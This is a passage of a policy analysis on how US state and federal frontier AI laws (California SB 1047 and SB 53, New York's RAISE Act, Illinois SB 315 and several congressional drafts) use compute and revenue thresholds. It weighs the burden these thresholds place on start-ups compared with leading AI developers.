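A cost test is more likely to miss shared costs than to count them twice. Suppose one company spends $90 million training a model, and an unrelated company spends another $90 million training it further. The model has cost $180 million to train, but neither company has spent $100 million, and it is unclear whether SB 1047 would have applied to either. Two companies that planned this together would have been less likely to avoid the bill's requirements, because it treated a group "acting in concert" as one person.

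The fine-tuning rule also left the original developer with much of the responsibility for what others did to its model. The Assembly committee doubted that this was feasible. It cited a leaked figure of 13 trillion tokens for GPT-4's training and OpenAI's statement that 50 to 100 examples can start to change a model's behaviour. Those examples amount to roughly 200,000 tokens, about one 65-millionth as much data. The final text is confusing because, read literally, it does not count a copy fine-tuned for less than $10 million as a "derivative" of the original. But the developer still had to explain how its tests dealt with later modifications. This burden would have been heaviest for companies that let anyone download their models, as some start-ups do.

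The second objection, from Appenzeller and Perault, is that many models would exceed $100 million once research costs are included. They estimate that up to 90% of a model's true cost comes before the final training run, in data work, experiments and failed attempts. But New York's bill counted only the computing used in the final run, and SB 1047 counted only the computing used to train the model. If the final run is 10% of the total, a developer would have to spend about $1 billion on a model before New York's test applied to it. Excluding research therefore makes the threshold more generous to start-ups.

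Their most striking example has the same problem. They say the final training of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which DeepSeek built from one of Meta's models, cost less than $1,000, but estimate that all the research behind it by both companies cost closer to $1 billion. Under either bill, the relevant figure would have been the cost of the final training.

Their colleague Anjney Midha had raised similar doubts while SB 1047 was before the legislature, asking in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024) whether the $100 million would include data, researchers' salaries, human feedback, earlier training runs and the cost of the original model. The bill already counted only computing costs, which clearly excluded data purchases and salaries. It was less clear whether earlier runs counted, a question New York later settled by counting only the final run.

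The price of computing is harder to determine. Nvidia A100 chips running at half their rated speed would need about 178 million chip-hours to perform 10^26 operations, which would cost $89 million at $0.50 an hour and $178 million at $1. SB 1047 required only that a developer's cost estimate be reasonable, and cloud companies charge less for long contracts than for short rentals, so a developer near the cost threshold could have had some choice about which side it was on.

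### The objection that survives

Appenzeller and Perault's third argument is that investors fund small AI developers precisely so that they can train models, so high training spending doesn't show that a company is large or established. Under either bill, a start-up with no sales and a $120 million training run would have had the same duties as Google.

Appenzeller and Perault themselves estimate that a developer whose final training run is expensive enough to meet the threshold may have spent more than $1 billion on the model in total. If that is right, very few early-stage start-ups would reach the threshold, and those that did would have plenty of money for lawyers and auditors. They might still have no profits, though, and their investors could stop funding them at any time.

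Appenzeller and Perault want revenue tests instead, because a company with high sales has already succeeded in the market and has money for compliance. They suggest borrowing a cutoff of $550 billion from a federal competition bill or $100 billion from a proposal in Texas. They reject a $5 million test proposed in Colorado as far too low. Three states have since adopted a $500 million test, which is 1/200 of the Texas figure. When Appenzeller and Perault wrote, a $100 billion test would have exempted OpenAI and Anthropic as well as small companies.

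Their firm has a direct interest in the answer. In its 2024 letter, a16z said that funds it manages held stakes in nearly 100 AI developers. That interest may help explain why they prefer such high thresholds, but it doesn't make their argument wrong, and investors know better than most how start-ups spend their money.

### New York's first version

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a more carefully worded cost test than California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. As in California, developers were to estimate that cost from average cloud prices. *RTFB*, a close reading of the bill posted on LessWrong, calls the definition "as clear and generous as one could hope".

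The Act also counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. An earlier version had no minimum, so even a model distilled for a few hundred dollars could have counted as one. A comment on *RTFB* describes a hypothetical hedge fund that comes under the law because an intern distilled one of Meta's models.

The duties applied only to a "large developer", which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. This protected small companies that relied on distillation. A start-up whose only model was a $6 million distillation would have had a frontier model but no duties, and would have needed 17 such models to exceed $100 million. The rule mainly affected companies that had already trained an expensive model and then made cheaper ones from it.

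New York's bill was also easier on developers than SB 1047 because it required a safety protocol before they deployed a model, rather than before they trained one. It exempted universities doing academic research. If a developer sold all its rights in a model, the buyer took over its duties, even if the buyer had never trained a model.

Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, said the bill applied only to "the absolute largest builders", according to TechSpective's *Prudent Guardrails for the AI Race* (2025). "The biggest spenders" would have been more accurate, because the bill's test was based on training costs. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that a test of computing costs could cover a different group of companies from California's revenue test.

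New York amended the RAISE Act in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. The amendments removed the cost test and the rule on distilled models, the Center for Data Innovation reports. New York adopted California's $500 million revenue test instead. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first offence and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

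The change brought some developers into coverage and took others out. In the hypothetical examples below, each developer has trained one model, and every model except the distilled one took more than 10^26 operations to train.

| Cost of final run | Annual sales | SB 1047 or New York's first version | New York's law as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 million | $20 million | Full duties | Lighter duties |
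| $150 million | $10 billion | Full duties | Full duties |
| $80 million | $20 million | None | Lighter duties |
| $80 million | $10 billion | None | Full duties |
| $6 million (distilled) | $20 million | None | None |

The amendment helps the start-up with a $150 million run but slightly hurts the one with an $80 million run, which now has to publish a report on its model and report serious incidents. As computing gets cheaper, more small developers will be in the second start-up's position.

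### A developer with capital but few sales

A laboratory that has raised $1 billion but has no sales would face full duties under a training-cost test if it planned a training run with $120 million of rented computing. If compliance cost $3 million, or 0.3% of the capital raised, that expense alone would be unlikely to stop it.

SB 1047 would have required the laboratory to finish its security measures and safety protocol before it started training. The run uses $30 million of computing a month, so if the chips were already rented and sat idle for a month, the delay would cost ten times as much as the rest of the laboratory's compliance. An established developer that already had a protocol could update it while its other models kept earning money. New York's first RAISE Act would have avoided this delay, since its duties began at deployment.

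The laboratory could limit itself to a $99 million training run and still improve its models each year without coming under the law, because falling prices would let it buy more computing for the same money. But if a competitive frontier model takes billions of dollars in capital, as WIRED put it, a company that stays below $100 million has probably given up on matching the leaders. A cost test protects small developers that don't compete at the frontier, but it gives a well-funded challenger that has no customers yet the same duties as the leaders.

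## California's SB 53 and its revenue test

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, training compute determines whether a developer has any duties, and revenue determines how many. A well-funded laboratory with no customers therefore has fewer duties than a company like Google.

### Two tiers of developer

The 10^26 operations that make a company a frontier developer include those used in the original training run and in any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material change the developer makes afterwards. A developer that uses 9 × 10^25 operations to build a model and another 2 × 10^25 to improve it therefore crosses the threshold. Operations the developer intends to use also count, so it becomes a frontier developer when the training run starts. A company that trained one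 such model and then stopped training models would still be a frontier developer, because the status has no end date.

A company that adapts someone else's model probably has no duties under SB 53 unless its own computing meets the law's threshold. The definition refers to the computing that "the person has used, or intends to use", which seems to exclude what the original developer used.

Most of the work falls on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue.

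| Subject | Frontier developer with $500 million or less | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Report on each new or substantially modified model | Seven basic facts, such as release date, languages and intended uses | The same facts, plus summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Same |
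| Public statements | No misleading claims about catastrophic risk | Same, and none about compliance with its own framework |
| Safety staff who raise concerns | No retaliation; notice of their rights | Same, plus an anonymous internal channel |
| Safety framework | None | Publish it, follow it and review it every year |
| Risks from the company's own use of its models | None | Summary to the state, normally every three months |
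| Civil penalty | None in the Act | Up to $1 million per violation |

The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The framework must explain the developer's approach to ten topics, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, protects model parameters and uses outside assessors.

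The penalty clause, in the last row of the table, covers only large frontier developers, so the gap between the tiers is wider than the list of duties suggests. A smaller developer that never published its basic report would break the law, but the Attorney General could not fine it under this Act. Its safety staff could still sue over retaliation, and a court could make the company pay their legal fees. A smaller developer that complies needs a web page for each model, a yearly notice to some employees and someone who knows where to report an incident. That probably costs tens of thousands of dollars a year, less than the cheapest outside audit.

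### How $100 million became $500 million

SB 53 had no revenue test at first. The version current in early July 2025 applied all its duties to every developer above 10^26 operations and included a finding that this threshold "captures only highly resourced developers". The final Act does not include that finding.

On 16 July the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered amendments that added a second test, annual revenue above $100 million. The committee's analysis for that hearing, *SB 53* (2025), gives the purpose as "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". The academics who advised Newsom had also warned against using compute alone. California's first revenue threshold came from one of the leading laboratories, Anthropic, which had mentioned the $100 million figure nine days before the hearing when it described its own proposal for a transparency law.

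The same amendments added yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to develop. The bill also let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027.

The legislature had dropped or changed most of this by September. In its analysis of 11 September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes made since July to address opponents' concerns: the legislature had raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, dropped the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed the Attorney General's power over the definitions and created the lower tier. An explainer written that summer may therefore describe duties that never took effect.

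The changes did not help all smaller developers equally, as three hypothetical companies that have each trained a model above 10^26 operations can show:

| Annual revenue | Early July text | After the July amendments | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | Full duties | None | Lighter duties |
| $300 million | Full duties | Full duties | Lighter duties |
| $600 million | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties |

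The company with $300 million in revenue gained the most. The one with $50 million went from being fully exempt to having to submit a basic report and report incidents, though without fines. The one with $600 million has full duties in every version, but the legislature lightened them.

The changes to penalties were also uneven. The July amendments capped fines at $10,000 for an unknowing violation that endangered no one, such as a late report, and gave first offenders 30 days to correct it. The cap for the worst repeated violations was $10 million. The final Act bases fines on severity, with a single cap of $1 million, and allows no time for correction. The lower top fine helps leading developers that fear a very large penalty. A company that has just crossed the threshold and is filing for the first time is more likely to make a paperwork error, and its maximum fine for one is now a hundred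 times higher, though courts would presumably set a much smaller amount for a minor error.

Removing the Attorney General's power may also have disadvantaged smaller developers. The July text did not allow the Attorney General to add developers that were less well resourced or significantly behind the frontier. But the Attorney General could have raised the thresholds to release companies that had fallen behind the leaders. Now only the legislature can raise them.

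### Who wanted the exemption?

Three trade groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet, objected to any size test. They argued in a joint letter that the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size" because a small company can build a dangerous model, citing DeepSeek as an example. They also quoted Bommasani and colleagues' warning against thresholds based on company size. The committee had relied on the same researchers' doubts about compute to justify adding a company-size threshold.

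As with SB 1047, this opposition fits the theory of raising rivals' costs. But any company would rather not be singled out, and the safety argument is sound whatever the motive. The legislature partly conceded that argument in the Act's findings, where it wrote that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation may then be needed.

Anthropic's conduct is harder to explain as a plan to burden smaller rivals. Its $100 million threshold would have put full duties on a rival with $300 million in revenue, but the company still supported the bill after the threshold rose to $500 million. This isn't strong evidence against such a plan, because few rivals had revenue between those two thresholds.

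### Is anyone in the middle tier?

SB 53's revenue exemption helps only developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have $500 million or less in revenue. Developers below the compute threshold would have no duties under the law even without the revenue test.

No public list shows which companies are in the middle tier. SB 53 does not require developers to register, and the seven facts in a basic report do not include training compute or revenue. A reader could find such a report on a start-up's website and not know whether the law required it.

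Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the law covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The number is plausible, but the article also states that no current model exceeds 10^26 operations, although Grok 3 had passed that level seven months before Newsom signed the Act. If no model had passed it, a company could qualify only by having begun a larger training run, whatever its revenue.

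Epoch AI's data from mid-2025 are a better guide, and they show four candidates above 10^26: Anthropic, xAI, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have far more than $500 million in revenue. xAI sold much less, but it had merged with the social network X in March 2025, and X's advertising sales count towards its total. No known developer was therefore in the middle tier at that date. The smaller companies on Epoch's list, such as Mistral and Inflection, would have needed almost ten times as much compute to enter it.

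The exemption has probably covered very few companies so far, and perhaps none. However, the data are more than a year old, and a lab that has raised billions could have passed 10^26 operations since then without announcing it.

Companies may also pass through the middle tier quickly. Suppose a laboratory releases its first frontier model in July 2027 and earns $200 million in revenue that year and $900 million the next. The revenue test looks back at the previous calendar year, so the laboratory has the lighter duties until 1 January 2029, when it becomes a large developer. The exemption gives it eighteen months after launch to hire a safety team and write a framework, which helps a newcomer when delay would hurt most. A laboratory whose model does not sell could stay in the tier for longer, but it would be little threat to the leading companies.

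Forecasts put dozens of models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and hundreds by 2030. They suggest that the tier will not stay empty, because cheaper computing lets companies with modest sales train models that large.

Companies below both thresholds may still be affected, because a legal exemption does not stop large customers from asking for safety documents. Brookings expects customers, investors and acquirers to start treating safety reports as normal, which could lead start-ups to produce them voluntarily. Some venture capital investors told its researchers or said publicly that such expectations could raise costs for the companies they fund, while others see good governance as a sign that a company is ready to grow.

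### Whose revenue counts

The $500 million threshold counts a developer's gross revenue from every line of business worldwide. It also counts the revenue of affiliates, meaning any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner.

This rule stops a large company from avoiding the full duties by placing its AI work in a small subsidiary. It also means ownership can matter more than the developer's size. For example, two developers might each have trained a model above 10^26 operations and have $30 million in annual sales. A carmaker with $20 billion in sales owns the first outright, so the first has the full duties. The second is independent apart from the same carmaker's 20% stake, so it has the lighter duties unless that stake gives the carmaker control. The rule makes sense if the parent company pays for compliance. It works less well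 if an investment fund controls both the developer and an unrelated retailer, because the retailer's sales count even though the developer can't spend that money.

The Act does not define control. A start-up with a powerful investor might need a lawyer to find out which tier it is in.

Because the test uses gross revenue, two developers that keep the same amount of money can be in different tiers. A developer that sells $600 million of access to its models and pays $400 million of that to a cloud company still has $600 million in gross revenue if its accounts treat the payment as an expense. A developer that licenses its model to an independent distributor for a $200 million royalty may count only the royalty.

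### The cliff at $500 million

Some observers, according to Brookings, worry that this "regulatory cliff" could encourage companies to stay just below either threshold.

Whether a company would profit from keeping its revenue at the $500 million threshold depends on how fast it is growing. If the full duties cost $10 million a year, which is well above the estimates for testing, audits and paperwork, and a company keeps 20 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales, it needs another $50 million in sales to cover them. A mature company that expected its revenue to stay between $500 million and $550 million would therefore earn more by stopping at the threshold. A company that triples its sales every year passes through that range in about a month, so it has no reason to slow down.

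Companies would be more tempted to move sales from one year to the next. A company that expects to end 2027 with $505 million in sales could postpone $6 million of work until January, finish at $499 million and keep the lighter duties throughout 2028, saving $10 million. Accounting rules limit such shifts, and few companies will be close enough to the threshold to use them. A company that triples its sales each year has only about a 4% chance of ever ending a year between $500 million and $525 million.

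Splitting the company in two would not help, because both halves would be affiliates.

The effect of the compute threshold depends on a company's revenue. For a start-up with few sales, exceeding 10^26 operations adds only the lighter duties, so it has little reason to train a weaker model to avoid them. For a software company or bank with $5 billion in sales, crossing the threshold adds every duty in the Act. An established firm considering its own frontier model would therefore take on more duties than a start-up, though it can also afford them more easily.

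California gives newly large developers no grace period. A company that had $501 million in revenue in 2026 needs a published framework on 1 January 2027. It will usually be able to predict this several months ahead, but it may not know its final revenue until after the duties have begun.

### The same duties at $600 million and $65 billion

The Act makes no distinction among developers above $500 million in revenue, so one with $600 million has the same duties as one with annualized revenue of $65 billion. If each spends an assumed $10 million a year on compliance, the cost is 1.7% of revenue for the first and 0.015% for the second, a ratio of about 108 to 1. The maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.17% of the smaller company's revenue and 0.0015% of the larger one's.

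If the smaller company had a profit margin of 5%, it would earn $30 million a year and the programme would cost a third of that. If it were losing money, as many AI developers are, its investors would have to cover the cost. The company has too much revenue to qualify for the exemption, even if it makes no profit.

However, SB 53 does not require a $10 million programme. The committee stressed in September that the bill sets no particular standard for the disclosures. A developer must describe how it approaches each of the ten topics and then do what it has promised. A company with one model can write a shorter framework, run fewer tests and spend perhaps $2 million, or 0.3% of $600 million. This freedom reduces the burden on smaller covered firms more reliably than the revenue threshold does. It is also worse for safety, because a company short of money can lawfully promise little.

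The leading developers spend more because they have promised more, and SB 53 makes those promises binding. A large frontier developer can be fined for not following its own framework, so a long, ambitious framework creates more ways to break the law than a short one. In this respect the Act is harder on the leading developers, unless they shorten their frameworks in response.

### Who can change the thresholds

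The Department of Technology, in its yearly recommendations on the definitions, has to aim for a "frontier developer" test that covers developers who are themselves at the frontier and a "large" test that covers the well-resourced ones among them. It has to consider similar thresholds in federal and international rules, and advice from academics, companies and the open-source community. It should also prefer simple tests that developers can apply before they start training and that outsiders can verify.

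The present tests only partly meet these aims. A developer can calculate its compute in advance, but it can't be sure of next year's revenue tier until this year ends. Outsiders often can't verify either figure for a private company, because the company doesn't have to publish its accounts or training compute.

SB 53's goal of covering only frontier developers will become harder to meet as training runs grow and the compute threshold stays fixed. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* accepts that the compute and revenue thresholds keep the law's scope clear and narrow for now, but argues that the definition of a frontier model needs improvement. The $500 million revenue threshold does not rise with inflation either, so the law will slowly cover smaller companies unless the legislature acts.

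In *Trust but Verify*, a report on carrying out SB 53 from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say it is still an open question which companies such laws should cover. They list this question, along with the level of detail in safety frameworks and the handling of incident reports, among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. They see SB 53's main purpose as producing evidence about those risks for future policy.

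That purpose counts against a generous exemption. A developer in the middle tier never has to publish a risk assessment, so the state would learn little about its models until something went wrong. To get more evidence, the department could recommend that these developers state their training compute and summarise any risk tests they have already run. This would add little cost, because most of the expense is in doing the tests.

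### New York's amended RAISE Act

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the template shared by California, New York and Illinois as the basis for a national standard. A developer can use one framework and one model report in all three states with small changes. The three laws differ mostly in deadlines, fees and audits.

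| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration by large developers | None | Disclosure statement, renewed every two years | Disclosure statement, renewed every year |
| Agency costs | No charge to developers | Large developers share them | Fees and assessments on large developers |
| Yearly outside audit | None | None | From 2028 |
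| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

In all three states, a shorter deadline applies if lives are at imminent risk.

The 72-hour deadline is one of the few ways New York requires more of a small frontier developer than California does. The 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so a laboratory with a few dozen employees needs someone who can make that judgement over a weekend. As in California, though, the penalty clause in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* names only large frontier developers.

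A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the costs of running the law. In the statement, a private company must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has done so in the past five years, while a company with publicly traded shares must name only owners of 50% or more. A start-up that has just qualified as a large frontier developer would therefore reveal much more about its investors than Google or Microsoft would. Compiling the list costs little, but some investors may dislike the publicity if the state releases it.

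The cost-sharing rule could matter more, because the Act does not specify what the "pro rata shares" are based on. Suppose the new office costs $10 million a year and only two companies pay, one with $600 million in revenue and the other with $65 billion. Equal shares would be $5 million each, or 0.8% of the smaller company's revenue. If shares were proportional to revenue, the smaller company would pay about $91,000 and the larger one the rest.

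If five to eight companies shared the bill, each would pay less, but the choice of formula would still matter. Dividing the same $10 million equally among eight would cost the $600 million company $1.25 million, which is more than many estimates of its paperwork costs. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that the office is part of the Department of Financial Services and has power to make rules. It could therefore choose the formula without new legislation. A formula based on revenue would make this the only cost in the three state laws that grows in proportion to a company's size.

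Only large developers pay. A frontier developer with $499 million in revenue pays nothing, so equal shares would also make the cliff steeper.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in early July 2026, is the only US law that requires independent audits of AI laboratories' safety practices, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). The requirement starts in 2028, so a large developer that operates in both Illinois and California will need an auditor two years sooner than it would have under the July 2025 amendments, whose audit requirement California dropped.

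Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed in May, the auditor examines whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, describes any material departures and assesses the developer's internal controls. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

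At the prices in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a company with $600 million in revenue would spend about 0.05% of that revenue on the cheapest audit and at least 0.17% on a deeper one. For a company with $65 billion in revenue, the cost is too small to matter. The price will probably rise with the length of the developer's framework, because the auditor has to check whether the company kept the commitments in it.

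Finding an auditor may be harder than paying for one. California's committee chose 2030 because it had heard that the auditing market was immature. Illinois has given the market about eighteen months to mature. The ban on financial ties excludes some candidates, and the leading laboratories will probably hire the best remaining ones first. A company that becomes large after 2028 has 90 days before the audit duty applies to it, which could be tight if few firms are qualified. If those firms were fully booked, the company would have to wait or pay more.

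Illinois also charges a fee with its disclosure statement. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the bill does not specify the amount. A company that fails to file can face penalties of up to $1,000 a day. Even a full year at that rate would total $365,000, so the penalties are a bigger concern for a company that overlooks the form than for one that can't afford to file it.

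The May amendment gives smaller firms more certainty than California's Act about who counts as the developer of a modified model. Under the amendment, someone who modifies a frontier model becomes a frontier developer only if they meet the definition for the modified version. The company that trained the original is not the developer of a version made by an unrelated company. This protects developers that let anyone download their models, since they can't control or report on what strangers do with them. The trade groups had asked California for similar wording in 2025 without success.

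All three states let developers satisfy some state duties by meeting an equivalent federal standard. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Illinois allows this only if the federal standard requires outside audits at least as rigorous as the state's own. If a federal law did not require audits, developers would still have to pay for the Illinois audit unless Congress also overrode the state law.

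## Federal proposals in the United States

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI. In 2026 its members put forward four proposals, and Anthropic privately circulated a fifth. All five would put the Commerce Department in charge. They differ in whom they cover and in how easily the government could hold a model back.

| Proposal | Who would have duties | Probably the costliest duty |
|---|---|---|
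| Great American AI Act, draft (June) | Developers above 10^26 FLOP with revenue above $50 million; heavier duties above $500 million | Outside audits twice a year |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Developers above 10^26 FLOP, a figure the department could change; heavier duties for larger developers | Continuing assessment by licensed auditors |
| Anthropic's draft (leaked in October) | Developers above 10^25 FLOP, probably with a test of AI revenue or research spending | Outside evaluation |
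| MONITOR Act (December) | Developers of advanced AI models | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, draft (December) | Developers of frontier models | Government testing before any use, and possible limits on the pace of development |

None of these is close to passing. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees had approved eleven AI bills by 17 September, but none had reached the House floor. The two December proposals are days old. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares their duties but gives no numerical thresholds for them. The thresholds will matter because the same approval rule could affect five companies at one threshold and fifty at another.

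### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. The draft mostly copies California's definitions, but it counts a company as a frontier developer only if its gross revenue exceeds $50 million, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out. A company that had raised $2 billion and sold $30 million of services would therefore have no duties as a frontier developer, however capable its model. California requires a basic report and incident reports from such a company. The federal draft might have removed those requirements, because for three years it would have overridden state laws on developing AI models.

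A developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire a private auditor licensed by the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AI Tool Briefing's *Great American AI Act*, which relies on FedScoop's reading of the draft, says the audits would happen twice a year and give the auditor full access to records, staff and systems. At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, two of the cheapest audits would cost $0.6 million to $1.2 million a year. Two deeper audits would cost at least $2 million, which is about 0.4% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

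The penalties could hurt a company with $500 million in revenue much more than one with $65 billion. The Future of Privacy Forum puts the maximum at $1 million a day, so a 30-day violation could cost $30 million, which is 6% of the smaller company's revenue and about 0.05% of the larger one's.

The draft might still affect companies it does not cover. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) reports the law firm Taft's view that covered developers would pass some obligations on to suppliers and customers through contracts.

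The override of state law drew the most criticism. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged that the override made it harmful on balance. A single national rule would save every covered developer some duplicate filings. That saving is a fixed amount, so it would be a larger share of a smaller developer's income.

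Seven weeks after the draft's release, its sponsors and four other members, from both parties, introduced the part on frontier oversight as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (*Congress moves at tech pace*). *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) says the bill keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but lets the Commerce Department adjust it by rule. Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework, and the very largest would also need licensed auditors. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the bill also includes a power to suspend a model's development or deployment.

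The department could raise the figure as training runs grow, which would exempt companies whose runs no longer reached it. The European Commission has a similar power over the EU's threshold but had not used it by July 2026. The department could also lower the figure, and companies would then lobby the department instead of Congress. A large laboratory with a Washington office is better able to do this than a company that has not yet trained its first large model.

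Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues report that the new version sets no binding federal safety standards and leaves stronger state laws in place, and that Obernolte has not formally joined it. A developer in Illinois would therefore still need the state's yearly audit from 2028.

### The bill Anthropic circulated

Anthropic shared its draft AI safety bill with a few congressional offices before Politico published it on 16 October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes the bill's main duties. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check laboratories' models. A laboratory could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours.

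Safety advocates attacked the draft for requiring too little. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that evaluators could certify themselves, and quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who expects evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Self-certification is a serious weakness in a safety law, but it also saves small developers money, because licensed auditors would be scarcer and the leading laboratories could book them first. A company that wanted to raise its rivals' costs would have done better to propose strict licensing.

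The draft would also make it hard for the government to stop a model. The department would have to convince a federal court of a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The court would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer. This protection benefits the leading companies most, because their models are the most likely to be that dangerous.

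Hashim sees the draft as Anthropic's attempt to protect itself after being targeted by the government. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, also thinks Anthropic put its business interests first. All three accuse Anthropic of self-interest, but Hashim and Mowshowitz think it wants light rules for itself, while Sacks thinks it wants heavy rules for others.

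Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company would revise the wording on state laws. Cimino defended a meaningful standard of proof for blocking models but agreed that it must not be so high that nobody uses the power.

### Would it cover most of Silicon Valley?

Sacks objects to the draft's compute threshold. In the post that 24/7 Wall St. reproduces, Sacks wrote that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the draft would eventually cover far more companies than those.

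The draft probably sets a threshold for the developer's size as well as for training compute. Cimino describes it as a translation of Anthropic's June 2026 Advanced AI Framework into legislative language. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* and Quartz (2026) both report that the Framework covers a model only if its training took more than 10^25 operations and its developer either earns more than $500 million in AI revenue or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. A faithful translation would include this size test, which makes a large difference to Sacks's charge.

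Sacks would have a good point about start-ups if there were no size test. At $1 an hour for an A100 chip, training with 10^25 operations costs about $18 million, which many venture-funded companies could pay. But "most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration, because most AI companies there build on other people's models and train nothing close to that scale. Kumar and Manning's middle forecast of 165 models above the threshold by the end of 2028 would mean dozens of developers worldwide.

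With the size test, early-stage start-ups drop out. Four invented companies show who remains:

| Developer | SB 53 | Great American AI Act draft | Anthropic's Framework | 10^25 FLOP alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up: 3 × 10^25 FLOP, $40 million in sales, $100 million in AI research | None | None | None | Covered |
| Efficient follower: 3 × 10^25 FLOP, $700 million in AI sales, $600 million in AI research | None | None | Covered | Covered |
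| Well-funded newcomer: 2 × 10^26 FLOP, $20 million in sales, $1.5 billion in AI research | Lighter duties | None | Covered | Covered |
| Bank: 2 × 10^26 FLOP, $10 billion in sales but $100 million from AI, $300 million in AI research | Full duties | Full duties | None | Covered |

Sacks is therefore probably wrong about start-ups in general. But the Framework would cover two kinds of company that California exempts or treats lightly, the efficient follower and the well-funded newcomer, and both compete directly with Anthropic. It would exempt the bank, which mostly doesn't compete with Anthropic. These choices suit Anthropic, but each also has a good safety reason. A capable model is no less dangerous because its developer has few customers, and a bank's sales of other products are a poor measure of its AI work.

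Whether the Framework will eventually cover today's start-ups is harder to judge. A company with $50 million in AI revenue that triples its sales every year passes $500 million in a little over two years. If the dollar thresholds stay fixed, the Framework will cover many of today's start-ups that succeed and also train large models, though they will no longer be small by then. For companies that adapt other developers' models, coverage depends on whether a final bill counts the original training run towards their compute total.

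### Amodei's reply to the capture charge

Beyond the compute threshold, Sacks complains that Anthropic uses fear of AI to obtain rules only it can easily meet. In an August 2026 response reported by Fortune, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He added that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low training costs, or apply only to cutting-edge models.

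In July 2025, Anthropic suggested a revenue threshold of $100 million. That September it endorsed SB 53, which sets a $500 million threshold for its heavier duties. The June 2026 Framework keeps the $500 million threshold but counts only AI revenue, so companies with other businesses are less likely to reach it. All three thresholds exempt ordinary start-ups.

The compute threshold moved in the opposite direction. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it called 10^26 operations "an acceptable starting point" and warned that some powerful models might fall below it. Nine months later it proposed 10^25. SB 53's threshold was about a fifth of the largest training run that Epoch AI had estimated by then. If Sacks is right that the leading models now take about 10^27 operations, the Framework's threshold is a hundredth of that. The size test therefore provides almost all of the protection for smaller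 firms, and one of its two parts, research spending, can cover a challenger before it has sold anything.

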